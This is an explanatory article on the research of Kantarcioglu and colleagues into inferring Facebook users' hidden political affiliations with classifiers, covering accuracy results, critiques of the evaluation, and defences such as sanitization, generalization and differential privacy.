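# Inferring Private Traits from Social Networks: The Work of Murat Kantarcioglu and Colleagues

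## What is an inference attack on a social network?

An inference attack uses available data to predict a fact that a person has not disclosed. Social networks are vulnerable to such attacks because their members publish so much about themselves and the people they know. Starting in 2009, Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, worked with colleagues on inference attacks against Facebook users and ways to prevent them.

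Suppose a Facebook user leaves the political field of her profile blank. She has joined a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, and most of her friends who state a political view call themselves liberal. An attacker who has seen thousands of other profiles knows how often users with such groups and friends are liberal, and can make a fairly confident guess about her. The guess could still be wrong, since people join groups for many reasons and have friends they disagree with. Her political affiliation is the hidden attribute, the undisclosed fact that the attacker tries to predict.

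### How a program makes the guess

In an inference attack, a social network is a set of users, each with profile details and links. A profile detail is one entry on a user's profile, such as a group they joined or a favourite film. A link is a friendship between two users.

An inference attack makes its guesses with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to categories. The labelled examples are users who have filled in the field to be guessed. *Inferring Private Information Using Social Network Data* (Lindamood, Heatherly and colleagues, 2009), the first publication of the Dallas group's project, used Facebook users who called themselves liberal or conservative. The researchers split these users at random into two halves. From one half, the training set, the classifier learned which details and friends go with which affiliation. It then predicted the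 hidden affiliation of each user in the other half, the test set, and the researchers compared its predictions with what the users had written. They did this five times and averaged the results. The split is necessary because a program could score perfectly on its training examples just by memorising them.

A remaining weakness is that everyone in the test set has disclosed the attribute, while the attacker's real targets have not, and the two groups may differ. Zheleva and Getoor (2009) give the example of age in *To Join or Not to Join*. Young people tend to publish their age and older people tend to keep it secret, so a classifier trained mostly on young people will misjudge older people.

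Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, also means little until one compares it with the majority guess, the accuracy of always predicting the most common category. Zheleva and Getoor tried to identify spammers on BibSonomy, a site for sharing bookmarks, and classified 94% of users correctly. Most of the labelled users were spammers, so calling everybody a spammer would have been correct for 92.2% of them.

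Links make a person's private traits easier to guess because friends tend to resemble each other. People meet at work, in class or through a hobby, so friends often have similar professions, ages or interests. How much a link helps depends on the attribute and the kind of friendship. For example, classmates are a better guide to a person's age than colleagues are.

Zheleva and Getoor illustrate the idea, and how the guess can fail, with an imaginary network of seven people. The hidden attribute is country of origin. Chris, Don, Emma and Fabio disclose theirs, and only Chris and Emma have the same one. Ana, Bob and Gia disclose nothing. An attacker who guesses the most common disclosed country assigns all three to Chris and Emma's country and is wrong each time. An attacker who looks at friends instead gets Ana right, because her friend Don comes from the same country. Bob comes from his friend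 Fabio's country, but he is also friends with Chris and Emma, so the attacker wrongly guesses their country because it is more common among his friends. Gia's friends all come from different countries, so the attacker has no basis for a guess.

### Who the attacker is

Lindamood and colleagues have in mind corporations that could run learning algorithms on data a social network has released. Such a company knows the users' names, their links, and the profile details they have left visible. Some users also disclose the attribute that others hide, and the company wants to infer it for the rest. Kantarcioglu mentioned some possible motives in a university interview, *Prof Warns of Risks on Social Network Sites* (2009). A retailer might want to know what people are likely to buy, and an employer whether an applicant would make a good employee. An insurer might raise a customer's premium because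 of something the customer had casually revealed.

Companies could easily obtain the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) found in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* that network operators shared data with advertisers, researchers and the developers of outside applications. The developers usually received it with identities attached, although most applications did not need them. A company could also collect profiles itself, as the Dallas researchers did with a program that downloaded Facebook pages. *Analyzing and securing social networks* (Thuraisingham, Abrol and colleagues, 2016), a later book by members of the group, has a chapter on releasing data to "semitrusted third parties". The phrase fits the attacker, who may have a good reason to hold the data and still use it to work out what people withheld.

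### How it differs from a breach and from re-identification

An inference attack needs no break-in, unlike a data breach, in which someone obtains a stored record without permission. The inferred fact may not appear anywhere in the data, because the user never entered it. Passwords and encryption don't protect against a recipient who has legitimate access. However, the attacker's inference is a guess and may be wrong.

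Database researchers had worried about something similar for decades. Bhavani Thuraisingham, one of Kantarcioglu's co-authors, had worked since the 1980s on the inference problem, in which users deduce information they aren't permitted to know from the answers to permitted database queries. In her standard example, the locations and missions of ships may each be unclassified, but the two together are classified. In *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*, an article that predates the Facebook work, she argued that data mining makes the problem worse because users with the right tools no longer need sophisticated reasoning. She proposed treating privacy as a version of the same problem.

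The Facebook case is harder in one respect. An administrator who knows that names and salaries are sensitive in combination can write a rule against releasing them together. It is much less obvious what rule to write about a favourite film, because its connection with politics is statistical and may be discovered only by a classifier. Later researchers kept the older vocabulary. Gong and Liu's *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Social Networks* uses "attribute inference" for attacks that draw on innocent-looking public information.

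In a re-identification attack, the attacker has data from which the operator has removed the names, and tries to put them back. Narayanan and Shmatikov did this to an anonymized map of who followed whom on Twitter by comparing it with the photo-sharing site Flickr. Their program started from a few known matches between the two sites and used each new match to find more, relying only on the pattern of connections. It could re-identify a third of the people who verifiably had accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12%. In an inference attack, by contrast, the attacker knows from the start who everybody is, and removing the names would at best delay him. An attacker who has re-identified a person may also go on to learn or infer something sensitive about them.

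### Two close predecessors

The earliest study the Dallas group built on was *Inferring Privacy Information From Social Networks* (2006), in which He, Chu and Liu asked how much friends' attributes reveal about a person. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each arrow carries a probability. The person is at the top, with arrows to the friends, and the calculation works backwards from the attributes the friends disclose to the person's probable attributes.

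For someone with *n* friends, of whom *k* have the attribute, the probability that the person has it too is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where

*a* = *p* × *s*^*k* × (1 − *s*)^(*n* − *k*)

*b* = (1 − *p*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *p* is the share of the whole population with the attribute. The "influence strength" *s* is the chance that a friend of someone with the attribute also has it, and *r* is the same chance for a friend of someone without it. If *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.7, *r* must be about 0.13 to keep the overall share at 30%. A person with three friends, two of whom have the attribute, then has about an 81% chance of having it. The chance is 22% if only one of the three has it and 2% if none do. The method uses a friend's own friends instead when that friend discloses nothing.

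He and colleagues tested this on 66,766 profiles from the blogging site LiveJournal, with about four million friendships between them. When 30% of members had the attribute, the majority guess was right about 70% of the time. The Bayesian network reached 95% accuracy at an influence strength of 0.9. At a strength of 0.3, it did no better than the majority guess, because friends of people with the attribute were then no more likely than anyone else to have it.

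They also tried hiding members' attributes at random, but this made surprisingly little difference. At an influence strength of 0.7, accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 81.5% when the share of members who disclosed the attribute dropped from 90% to 10%. Someone with many friends usually still has a few whose disclosures reveal the hidden attribute. They concluded that effective protection would require choosing what to hide, and left how to choose for future work.

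The friendships behind these figures were real, but the researchers invented the attribute and spread it along the links with a set probability. The experiment therefore measures what an attacker could do if friends resembled each other to a given degree, but not whether real friends are that similar.

Zheleva and Getoor used real attributes and got mixed results. In their scenario, some users have made their profiles private, but their friendships and group memberships remain visible, as was common at the time. For example, a Facebook user who hid her list of friends still appeared on the lists of friends who had not hidden theirs. The study compared eight attacks. The simplest attack that used links guessed that a user shared the most common value among their friends. Another gave a classifier the full list of each user's friends, so that it could learn which people were informative. A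 third did the same with groups. The table shows the attacks' accuracy when half of the profiles were private.

| Hidden attribute | Majority guess | Commonest value among friends | Classifier using friends | Classifier using groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country (Flickr) | 27.7% | 28.4% | 56.5% | 63.5% |
| Gender (Facebook) | 50.0% | 50.2% | 68.6% | 73.4% |
| Political views (Facebook) | 56.5% | 57.6% | 58.1% | 45.2% |

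Users' groups revealed more about their country and gender than their friends did. The most revealing groups were those whose members nearly all had the same value for a trait. When the attack on Flickr used only such groups, it predicted the country of about half the private users with 83.6% accuracy. Some of these groups did not look revealing, such as "::PONX::", which was named after a Mexican magazine. Membership in it suggested that a user who claimed to be from all over the world was likely from Mexico.

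None of the attacks worked on political views. This appears to conflict with the Dallas group's report at the same conference that they could classify Facebook users as liberal or conservative with up to about 80% accuracy, but the data differed a good deal. Zheleva and Getoor studied 965 first-year students at one small college, using favourite books, music and films in place of groups, and they suspected that the tastes of students that age may have little to do with their politics. They also sorted the students into six categories, including moderates and the apathetic. A simpler test of liberals against everyone else gave similar results, with 61.8% accuracy at best, but it still included the moderates. The Dallas group had dropped everyone who was neither liberal nor conservative, which probably made their task easier.

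Lindamood and colleagues cited both studies as related work and said that their own contribution was a way to choose the details and links whose removal best protects privacy. He and colleagues had left that question open. Zheleva and Getoor, however, had also studied protection. Their attack on Flickr stopped working once private users stayed out of the revealing groups, and they advised operators to remove such groups before releasing data. The Dallas group added a ranking that covered links as well as profile details, and measured how accuracy fell as they removed the top-ranked items. They called this sanitization, meaning the deletion or alteration of data before release so that hidden attributes are harder to predict.

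### The project and its authors

The group published its first results as a two-page poster at the World Wide Web conference in Madrid in April 2009. A longer technical report from the University of Texas at Dallas, *Preventing Private Information Inference Attacks on Social Networks*, described the full method the same year. Jack Lindamood, the poster's first author, gave Facebook as his affiliation. Raymond Heatherly was at Dallas with Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham.

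Kantarcioglu worked on protecting privacy before he studied inference attacks. His doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Data Mining and Processing on Horizontally Partitioned Data* (2005), dealt with data mining across organisations that each hold part of the records and want to keep them private. By 2009 he directed the Data Security and Privacy Lab at Dallas. In his interview that year, he spoke of the benefits of analysing social networks, such as finding out who is at risk of a sexually transmitted disease, and said he thought it was possible to get these benefits while protecting privacy. That helps to explain why the project looked for ways to delete data selectively, even though releasing nothing would be safest.

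A second poster followed in 2011 at the same conference, held that year in Hyderabad. *Automatic sanitization of social network data to prevent inference attacks* (Heatherly and Kantarcioglu, 2011) covered only the defence. The full journal article, *Preventing Private Information Inference Attacks on Social Networks* (Heatherly, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham, 2013), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* in August 2013. It kept the title of the 2009 technical report, but Lindamood was no longer an author and Heatherly had moved to biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University. The 2016 book by Heatherly, Kantarcioglu, Thuraisingham and three others returned to sanitization and separately discussed its effects on other kinds of attack and on the usefulness of the data.

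## How did the classifiers guess a hidden attribute, and how often were they right?

Lindamood and colleagues ran their downloading program on Facebook's Dallas/Fort Worth network. Facebook had regional networks at the time, and by default everyone in a network could see the full profiles of everyone else in it. The program gathered more than 167,000 profiles, with almost 4.5 million profile details and over 3 million links. It could not read the details of users who had changed the default setting, and it ignored friends outside the region. All but 22 users were connected to one another by chains of at most 16 links.

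The researchers used only the roughly one in five of these users, about 35,000 people, who called themselves liberal or conservative. In each of the five runs, they tested the classifiers on half of this group, about 17,500 people, so chance would usually change an accuracy figure by less than a percentage point.

### Guessing from profile details

The researchers started from naive Bayes, a long-established type of classifier. It begins with how common each affiliation is and adjusts the odds for every detail on the user's profile. For a user with details *d*₁ to *dₘ*,

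P(liberal | *d*₁, …, *dₘ*) ∝ P(liberal) × P(*d*₁ | liberal) × … × P(*dₘ* | liberal)

Here P(liberal) is the share of people in the training set who are liberal, and P(*d*₁ | liberal) is the share of those liberals who have the first detail on their profiles. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The classifier computes the same product for conservatives, scales the two results to add up to one, and picks the label with the larger result.

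In an invented example, a user belongs to a network where 45% of people are liberal and 55% are conservative. One detail on her profile is three times as common among liberals as among conservatives, and another is 1.5 times as common among conservatives as among liberals. The odds that she is liberal start at 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82 to 1. The first detail multiplies the odds by 3 and the second divides them by 1.5, giving 1.64 to 1, or a probability of about 0.62.

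The method is "naive" because it assumes that the details are independent of each other within each affiliation. Among liberals, for example, it assumes that people who have joined one group are no more or less likely to have joined another. Real profiles often violate this assumption. Suppose the invented user's two details were groups with almost identical members, each three times as common among liberals. The second group would add almost no information, so the right answer would be about 0.71, but naive Bayes multiplies by three twice and gets 0.88.

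This overconfidence harms accuracy less than one might expect, because accuracy depends only on which affiliation gets the highest probability. It matters more when a later step uses the probability itself.

Other classifiers, such as logistic regression, don't make the independence assumption. *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, a 2016 paper on the same kind of attack, mentions a comparison by Weinsberg and colleagues in which logistic regression did better than naive Bayes. An attacker with a better classifier might therefore have guessed more accurately than the Dallas group did.

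### Guessing from friends

Lindamood and colleagues compared four local classifiers. The details-only classifier uses only the user's own details. The links-only classifier predicts a user's affiliation from their friends' affiliations, giving more weight to similar friends. The average classifier takes the mean of these two estimates. The fourth was the researchers' own version of ordinary naive Bayes, which they included for comparison.

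They left the exact weighting formula to their technical report. A simple version, for illustration, would weight each friend by the number of profile details the two people share:

P(liberal | friends) = total weight of liberal friends / total weight of liberal and conservative friends

Suppose the invented user shares four details with her one liberal friend and three with each of her two conservative friends. The links-only estimate is then 4 / (4 + 3 + 3) = 0.40. Without the weights, it would be 0.33. Averaging 0.40 with the 0.62 from her profile details gives 0.51, so the average classifier narrowly labels her liberal.

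The links-only classifier still depends on profile details, because it uses them to weight friends by similarity. When the researchers deleted details but left every link in place, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, which they attributed to the weighting. An attacker who had only a list of friendships could not measure similarity this way and would have to count all friends equally or find other weights.

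### How accurate they were

The table gives the accuracy of each classifier before the researchers removed any data. Its last two columns show the gain over the majority guess, for which there are two conflicting figures.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gain if the majority guess is 55% | Gain if it is 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79.7% | 24.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Details only | 79.4% | 24.4 points | 15.4 points |
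| Ordinary naive Bayes | 75.3% | 20.3 points | 11.3 points |
| Links only | 71.6% | 16.6 points | 7.6 points |

Links clearly carry some information, but they added very little to the profile details. The average classifier beat the details-only classifier by 0.3 percentage points, or about 50 more correct guesses in a test set of 17,500 people. Lindamood and colleagues do not report how much the five runs varied, so it is hard to tell whether this gain was real.

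One likely reason is that the classifiers had few friends with known affiliations to learn from. Three million links among 167,000 people is about 36 friends each. If the users with a declared affiliation were evenly spread, only seven or eight of those friends would be openly liberal or conservative, and about four would be in the training set. The average profile, by contrast, had about 27 details. Friends and details also provide overlapping evidence, since people often join the same groups as their friends. Finally, a plain average gives the weaker links-only estimate as much weight as the stronger one, and a better way of combining them might have made more use of the links.

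Ordinary naive Bayes did worse than the details-only classifier, even though both draw on profile details. The researchers don't explain the difference. Ordinary naive Bayes probably used friendships too, because its accuracy changed when they deleted links, while the details-only classifier's accuracy stayed exactly the same. It may have done worse because it treated each friend as independent evidence. Friends who know each other tend to have similar politics for the same reasons, and naive Bayes would then count those reasons several times.

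The researchers also ranked profile details by how strongly each one revealed a user's affiliation across the whole network. The top-ranked detail pointed to liberals and the second to conservatives, and no other detail was nearly as revealing. The paper doesn't name either one. After the researchers removed both, accuracy was back at about its original level, so weaker clues must also have carried much of the information.

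Overall accuracy counts a guess made at 51% probability the same as one made at 99%. An attacker could act only on the confident guesses, which would usually be right more often, as with the most revealing groups on Flickr. The Dallas group did not publish accuracy by confidence level in 2009, so their figure of about 80% may understate the risk to users whose profiles reveal a lot and overstate it for those who reveal little.

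### What was the majority guess?

Slides about the study say that 55% of the 35,000 users were conservative, so always guessing "conservative" would be right 55% of the time. The 2009 paper does not give this percentage.

A remark in the paper suggests a higher figure for the majority guess. When the researchers deleted the most telling detail from every profile, the accuracy of the details-only classifier briefly fell sharply. Lindamood and colleagues explain that without this strong sign of liberal views, the classifier leaned towards "conservative", and its accuracy was about the same as guessing the majority for everyone. The axis of the chart showing the drop starts at 64%, so if the lowest point is on the chart, the majority guess must have been right at least about 64% of the time.

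The random splits can't explain the gap, because the share of conservatives in a random half of 35,000 people would almost never differ from the whole group's share by more than one percentage point.

The 55% figure seems more likely because it is stated directly as the share, whereas 64% depends on a loose comparison and the edge of a chart. The accuracy of the links-only classifier also fell to about 59% in one of the later experiments with links removed. When a classifier loses most of its evidence, its accuracy usually moves towards that of always guessing the majority, so a result well below 64% would be surprising if 64% were the baseline. It would still be possible, because a poor classifier can do worse than the majority guess.

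The attack works on either reading, but how well is less certain. If the lower figure is right, calling everybody conservative would be wrong for 45% of users, and the details-only classifier would avoid 54% of those mistakes. If the higher figure is right, it would avoid 43%. The results differ more for the links-only classifier, which would avoid 37% of the mistakes with the lower figure and 21% with the higher one.

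### Predicting friends together

A local classifier predicts each user separately and can learn nothing from friends who also hide their politics. Collective inference makes use of those friends by predicting everybody together. A standard method is relaxation labelling, which works as follows:

1. A local classifier gives each user with a hidden affiliation a starting probability of being liberal. Users who disclose their affiliation keep a probability of 1 or 0 throughout.
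2. For each hidden user, the program takes the average of their friends' current probabilities, with more weight for some friends than others if desired.
3. It blends this average with the user's own previous probability, using a number *β* between 0 and 1: new probability = (1 − *β*) × old probability + *β* × friends' average.
4. It reduces *β* and repeats steps 2 and 3 for everyone, until the probabilities settle.

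Reducing *β* stops the probabilities from swinging back and forth as friends keep changing each other's estimates.

Suppose Maria and Tom are friends and both hide their politics. A local classifier puts Maria's probability of being liberal at 0.80 and Tom's at 0.45. Maria has no other friends in the data, and Tom has one, who is openly liberal. With *β* at 0.5, Tom's friends average 0.90 in the first round, so his probability rises to about 0.68. Maria's falls to about 0.63 because Tom, her only friend, was initially rated slightly conservative. If *β* drops to 0.25 for the second round, Tom's probability rises to 0.71 and Maria's to 0.64. Tom's predicted affiliation has changed from conservative to liberal partly because of a guess about Maria, so if that guess is wrong, it makes his prediction less reliable too.

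Lindamood and colleagues left their detailed results for collective inference to the technical report, but their conclusion suggests that it did not raise the best accuracy. They state that local classifiers gave the highest accuracy, whatever combination of methods they tried. This makes sense because half of the users in their test disclosed their affiliation. Collective inference should help most when very few people disclose anything and the local classifiers have little data to learn from.

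### Getting more out of links

A 2009 extension of the group's work also took account of the type of link, so that a classifier can learn which kinds of friend best predict an attribute. The 2016 book by Thuraisingham and colleagues has a chapter on this extension.

A second extension, from 2011, added indirect friendships. A classifier that uses only links has little evidence about a user with few friends, but people two or more steps away may still resemble that user. Linking everyone to all their friends' friends would make the network enormous and connect many people who have little in common. The method therefore selects important people in the surrounding part of the network, using measures that account for the strength of connections, and a threshold controls how much the network grows. Thuraisingham and colleagues found that well-chosen extra links made classification more accurate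 on real social network data. The weak result for links in the first Facebook experiment may partly reflect how the researchers used the links.

### Were the right people tested?

The main objection to the accuracy figures is that everyone in the test had disclosed their politics, and people who hide theirs may be harder to predict. People who state their politics on Facebook probably care more about politics than average, and may join more political groups and have more friends who share their views. Someone who leaves the field blank may be uninterested in politics, in which case their profile probably contains fewer clues. Someone who is deliberately hiding their views may also avoid groups that would reveal them. Users who had restricted their whole profile are even harder to predict, because the program saw none of their details and the details-only classifier would have no data to use.

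The test also left out everyone who was neither liberal nor conservative. In a real attack, some of the people who leave the field blank would be moderates or have no political views, and a classifier with only two categories would get them all wrong. If they made up 30% of the targets, a classifier that was right about 79.7% of the rest would be right about only 56% overall. A third category would help, but moderates may be hard to recognise.

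On the other hand, a real attacker would have some advantages. He could train the classifier on all 35,000 users with a known affiliation instead of half, and he might find friends outside Dallas/Fort Worth whom the researchers' program had missed.

Lindamood and colleagues don't reply to the objection in their 2009 paper. In the technical report, they describe further experiments in which they varied the proportion of users who disclosed their affiliation. These can show how the attack performs when the attacker has less data to learn from, but the researchers could only check their predictions against users who had disclosed an affiliation. A direct test would require the true views of people who hide them on Facebook, which researchers could get by surveying a sample of them confidentially. The 2009 paper also reports results only for political affiliation. It mentions religious affiliation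 as something else users may not want to disclose, but has no figures for how well the classifiers could predict it.

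## Does deleting or blurring data stop the guessing?

Deleting data made the Dallas group's attack less accurate but did not stop it. In 2009, the researchers deleted the ten most revealing profile details from the network and the ten most revealing links from each user. Their best classifier's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.7%, which was still better than always guessing the most common answer.

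### Choosing what to delete

Lindamood and colleagues ranked all the details in the network by how likely each was to reveal a user's true affiliation, and deleted the top ten from every profile that had them. Then, for each user, they deleted the ten friendships that revealed most about that person. One list of details can serve the whole network because a detail such as a group can appear on thousands of profiles and means roughly the same on all of them, whereas a friendship mainly tells an attacker about the two people in it.

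The technical report sets out the ranking method. Ranking details only by comparing how common they are among liberals and among conservatives can waste deletions. Suppose 6% of liberals and 2% of conservatives belong to one group, while another group has five members, all liberal. The small group is stronger evidence about its members, but deleting it protects only five people. An operator who wants to lower an attacker's overall accuracy would delete the large group first. The five people would remain exposed, but this would barely affect the overall accuracy figure.

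Choosing which links to delete is harder on a real network, because the operator doesn't know the politics of someone who left the field blank. In the previous section's example, the attacker used the invented user's friends to estimate a 0.40 chance that she is liberal. If she is liberal, the attacker guesses wrong. But if the operator then deletes her link to one of her two conservative friends, the estimate rises to 4 / (4 + 3), or 0.57, and the attacker guesses correctly.

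Users could hardly do this by hand, because the ranking requires data on thousands of other people. So Heatherly and Kantarcioglu presented sanitization as an automatic process in their 2011 poster.

### Blurring and false data

In their 2013 article, Heatherly and colleagues devised three sanitization techniques for different situations. The sanitization chapter of the 2016 book by Thuraisingham and colleagues covers changing links and anonymizing details. It also has experiments on generalization, which replaces a specific detail with a broader category. For example, an operator might release "California" instead of "Mountain View, California", or an age range of 20–29 instead of 26.

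Generalization protects a user only if the broader category reveals less than the original detail. Suppose an operator replaces the name of a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws with a broader label. "Gun policy groups" would also cover groups that oppose those laws, so most of the political signal would disappear, while "progressive campaign groups" would keep nearly all of it. Generalization could even help the attacker. A classifier learns little from a detail that only three people in the training set share, but merging a hundred such details into one category may give it enough examples to learn from.

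An operator could also add false details that suggest the wrong trait. The Dallas group only deleted data in its 2009 experiments. In *Disclose More and Risk Less* (2018), Chen, He and colleagues also preferred hiding information to inventing it, because false entries in data tied to users' real identities can give people irrelevant news feeds and poor friend recommendations. They cite a survey in which students strongly opposed using fake information to protect their privacy on Facebook because it caused confusion.

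### How much accuracy fell

The table shows each classifier's accuracy in the 2009 experiments.

| Classifier | Nothing deleted | 10 links per user | 10 details | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79.7% | 78.0% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| Details only | 79.4% | 79.4% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 75.3% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 67.9% |
| Links only | 71.6% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

The researchers deleted the data before they split the users into training and test sets, so the classifiers learned from sanitized profiles. The figures therefore account for an attacker who retrains after sanitization.

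Deleting links alone gave almost no protection, lowering the attacker's best accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The links-only classifier lost 13 points, probably because users had so few friends with declared politics that deleting ten links left it with very little to use. But an attacker could ignore links and use the details-only classifier, which was still right 79.4% of the time.

Deleting details worked much better, cutting the attacker's best result to 71.8%. Links then predicted about as well as details. Deleting links as well lowered the best result by only 1.1 points more, because the attacker could still get 70.0% from the remaining details.

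Strangely, the table shows that the links-only classifier was about two points more accurate after the researchers deleted both details and links than after they deleted links alone. They don't explain why. Deleting details changes the weights the classifier gives to friends, and the new weights may have suited the few remaining links better.

How much the deletions reduced the attacker's advantage depends on which figure for the majority guess is right. If it is 55%, deleting both details and links cut the best classifier's lead from 24.7 percentage points to 15.7, a little over a third. If it is 64%, the lead fell from 15.7 points to 6.7, more than half. Either way, the attacker still guessed correctly for about 12,400 of the 17,500 people in the test set, down from about 13,900.

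### Why deleting one detail seemed to work better than deleting two

When the researchers deleted details one at a time, the accuracy of the details-only classifier dropped sharply after the first deletion and recovered after the second. It then fell gradually, by an average of just over one percentage point per detail, to 70.0% after ten deletions.

Lindamood and colleagues explain this by the order of the list. The top detail was a sign of being liberal, so deleting it tilted the remaining evidence towards "conservative". Deleting the next detail, a sign of being conservative, restored the balance.

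The invented user had one detail suggesting she was liberal and one suggesting she was not, which together gave her a 62% chance of being liberal. If the operator deletes only the liberal detail, her chance falls to 35%. If he deletes both, it returns to 45%, the share of liberals in her network. Any other details on her profile can still shift the prediction in either direction.

The drop in accuracy would not protect anyone for long, because an attacker could reverse it by deleting the conservative detail from his own copy of the data. He could discover this by testing his classifier on users whose politics he knows. The classifier improved when it lost more evidence, so it had not been using its evidence well.

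The experiment stopped at ten deletions, so it is unclear how many would bring accuracy down to that of the majority guess and keep it there. The average profile had about 27 details, and most users probably had only a few of the ten on the list, so the classifier could still use much of the typical profile.

### What the data lose

Lindamood and colleagues concluded that deleting both details and links lowered accuracy most, but was "probably infeasible" if social networks were to remain usable. They thought deleting only details was more promising, since it greatly reduced accuracy by itself. Their figures support this preference. Users had about 36 friends each, so deleting ten links would remove more than a quarter of a typical user's friendships, yet it lowered accuracy by only an extra 1.1 points. Deleting links would matter more if the operator had already deleted so many details that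 friends became the better guide to a user's private traits.

The 2009 experiments measured the accuracy of the guesses but not the usefulness of the remaining data, which Thuraisingham and colleagues treat separately in their book. The loss of usefulness depends on what the recipient wants to do with the data. Kantarcioglu's example of a beneficial use was finding people at risk of a sexually transmitted disease. A researcher tracing an infection through a network could hardly do without a quarter of the links, but a music service might be unaffected by the removal of ten political groups.

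How the attacker gets the data also matters. An operator who gives a file to another company can sanitize the file without changing the website, so users lose nothing. However, the Dallas researchers collected their profiles from pages that other members could see. To stop an attacker who does the same, the operator would have to hide groups and friendships on the site itself, where people use them.

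Protecting one attribute does not protect the others. The operator needs to know what users want to hide before he can rank details for deletion, and a list made to hide politics may do little to hide religion or sexual orientation. A separate list for each attribute would mean more deletions. Chen and colleagues point out that users also differ in what they consider secret. With a network-wide list, a group that hints at politics is deleted even from the profile of a member who is happy for everyone to know hers.

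### Attackers who adapt or know more

Heatherly and colleagues (2013) tried collective inference, which might undo some of the protection because it can draw on friends whose own attributes are hidden. They found that their sanitization methods made both local classifiers and relational classifiers, which use links between people, less effective. In *Collective Data-Sanitization for Preventing Sensitive Information Inference Attacks in Social Networks*, Cai, He and colleagues (2018) designed a defence that alters profiles and friendships together, specifically to counter collective inference.

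An attacker may also have information from elsewhere. *Bastırılmış Sosyal Ağlarda Olasılıksal Bir Çıkarım Saldırısı* (Altop, 2011), a master's thesis on probabilistic inference attacks, considered an attacker who already knows how strongly friendship and the hidden attribute are correlated. This attacker recovered most of the hidden values from the data of users' friends, even when a large share of the network's data was hidden. Because the attack relies on links, deleting only profile details would leave its main source of evidence in place. Someone who had downloaded the profiles before they were sanitized could also look up the deleted details.

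A company can also change its classifier to make hiding harder. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues studied "cloaking", in which users hide selected information from a company's model to change what it infers about them. They replicated a 2013 method by Kosinski and colleagues for predicting personal traits, then made a simple change to the modelling. The inferences stayed accurate, but users had to hide substantially more information to affect them. A model that relies on many weak clues would behave this way, because deleting a few makes little difference.

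Chen, Fraiberger and their co-authors also conclude, more hopefully, that a company wanting to give its users control can choose a model that makes cloaking easy. This does not help against an attacker who won't cooperate.

### Is there a guarantee?

The Dallas group's experiments show how much deletion hurt certain classifiers, but they cannot guarantee that a better one would do no better. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing data, offers a guarantee that holds whatever method the attacker uses. A release method *M* meets the standard if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

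P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

The number *ε* sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people more. If *ε* is 0.1, including someone's data can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely. Operators usually meet the standard by adding random noise to the statistics they publish.

Differential privacy limits how much a release can reveal as a result of including one person's data, but an inference attack can learn the pattern from everybody else's. Suppose an operator publishes the share of liberals in a large group, with enough noise to satisfy the definition of differential privacy. The figure would be almost the same with or without any one member's data. But if it is 90%, anyone who can see that a user belongs to the group can still guess her politics.

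It is also a poor fit for the releases the Dallas group studied, in which the recipient gets named individual profiles. Enough noise to hide what each person contributed would make those profiles nearly useless. So its absence from the 2009 defence is a less serious flaw than it might seem, although some limit on what an untested classifier could infer would still be valuable.

### Later defences

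Chen and colleagues tried to set such a limit while releasing as much useful data as possible. In their setting, a user logs in to an outside application with a social network account, and the application requests parts of the profile. They propose a privacy module on the network's servers that selects what to release for each request.

The module solves a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Each detail or link has a value to the application, and releasing it may also make a secret easier to guess. The aim is to

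maximize *p*(*T*), subject to *Φ*(*u*, *s*, *G*) ≤ *θ* for every secret *s* of user *u*

Here *T* is the released information and *p*(*T*) is its total value. *Φ* measures how much the published network *G* exposes the secret, and *θ* is the most exposure allowed. Valuing every item equally is the simplest choice, but the operator can give more weight to what the application needs.

In one of their examples, an attacker knows which combinations of attributes go with a salary of $80,000–85,000, and can infer with high probability that two people earn that much. The operator then hides some of their attributes. The remaining attributes are much weaker evidence, because only 25% of people aged 20–24 and 40% of engineers have such a salary. A friend exposes a third person's age, because about 75% of that friend's friends are in the same age group. Deleting that friendship makes the age hard to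 guess.

Unlike the network-wide list of ten details, this approach lets each user have different secrets and accounts for details that reveal little separately but a lot together. This makes the calculation much harder. Chen and colleagues offer one algorithm that aims to keep the data highly useful within the formal privacy limits, and a simplified one that needs much less computing. In tests on real social network data, both did better than the existing methods they were compared with.

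They assume a strong attacker who has almost the same data as the network and knows the statistical connections between public attributes and secrets. This is safer than assuming the attacker uses a particular classifier. The protection may still fail if the attacker has useful information that the network lacks, such as a person's accounts on other sites. The user must also trust the network completely, since the module needs access to the secrets to protect them.

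AttriGuard, another defence from 2018, makes small changes to a user's public data to push the attacker's classifier towards a wrong answer, rather than removing evidence. A few well-chosen changes can be more effective than many random ones, so the data may stay fairly useful. But the defender usually doesn't know which classifier the attacker has, and changes that fool one may not fool another. An attacker who expects the defence can also train on altered profiles. Students in the Facebook survey objected to faking information, and the same objection applies to AttriGuard if its changes include false entries.

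## What does the work imply about machine learning as a threat to privacy?

The Dallas group's work implies that one person's privacy depends partly on what others reveal. Leaving a fact off a profile may not keep it private, because a classifier can learn to infer it from people who do disclose it.

### How much of this the experiments support

The 2009 experiments directly support the claim that an attacker doesn't need access to a secret to infer it, since the best classifier correctly predicted about 80% of the affiliations hidden from it.

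An attacker can use friends' disclosures as evidence about a particular user, which is how the links-only classifier beat the majority guess. Strangers' disclosures also help, because a classifier learns from them what a group or a film suggests about a user. A single user can do little about the strangers, because removing one person's affiliation from a training set of thousands would probably have hardly changed the classifier, though the researchers did not test this.

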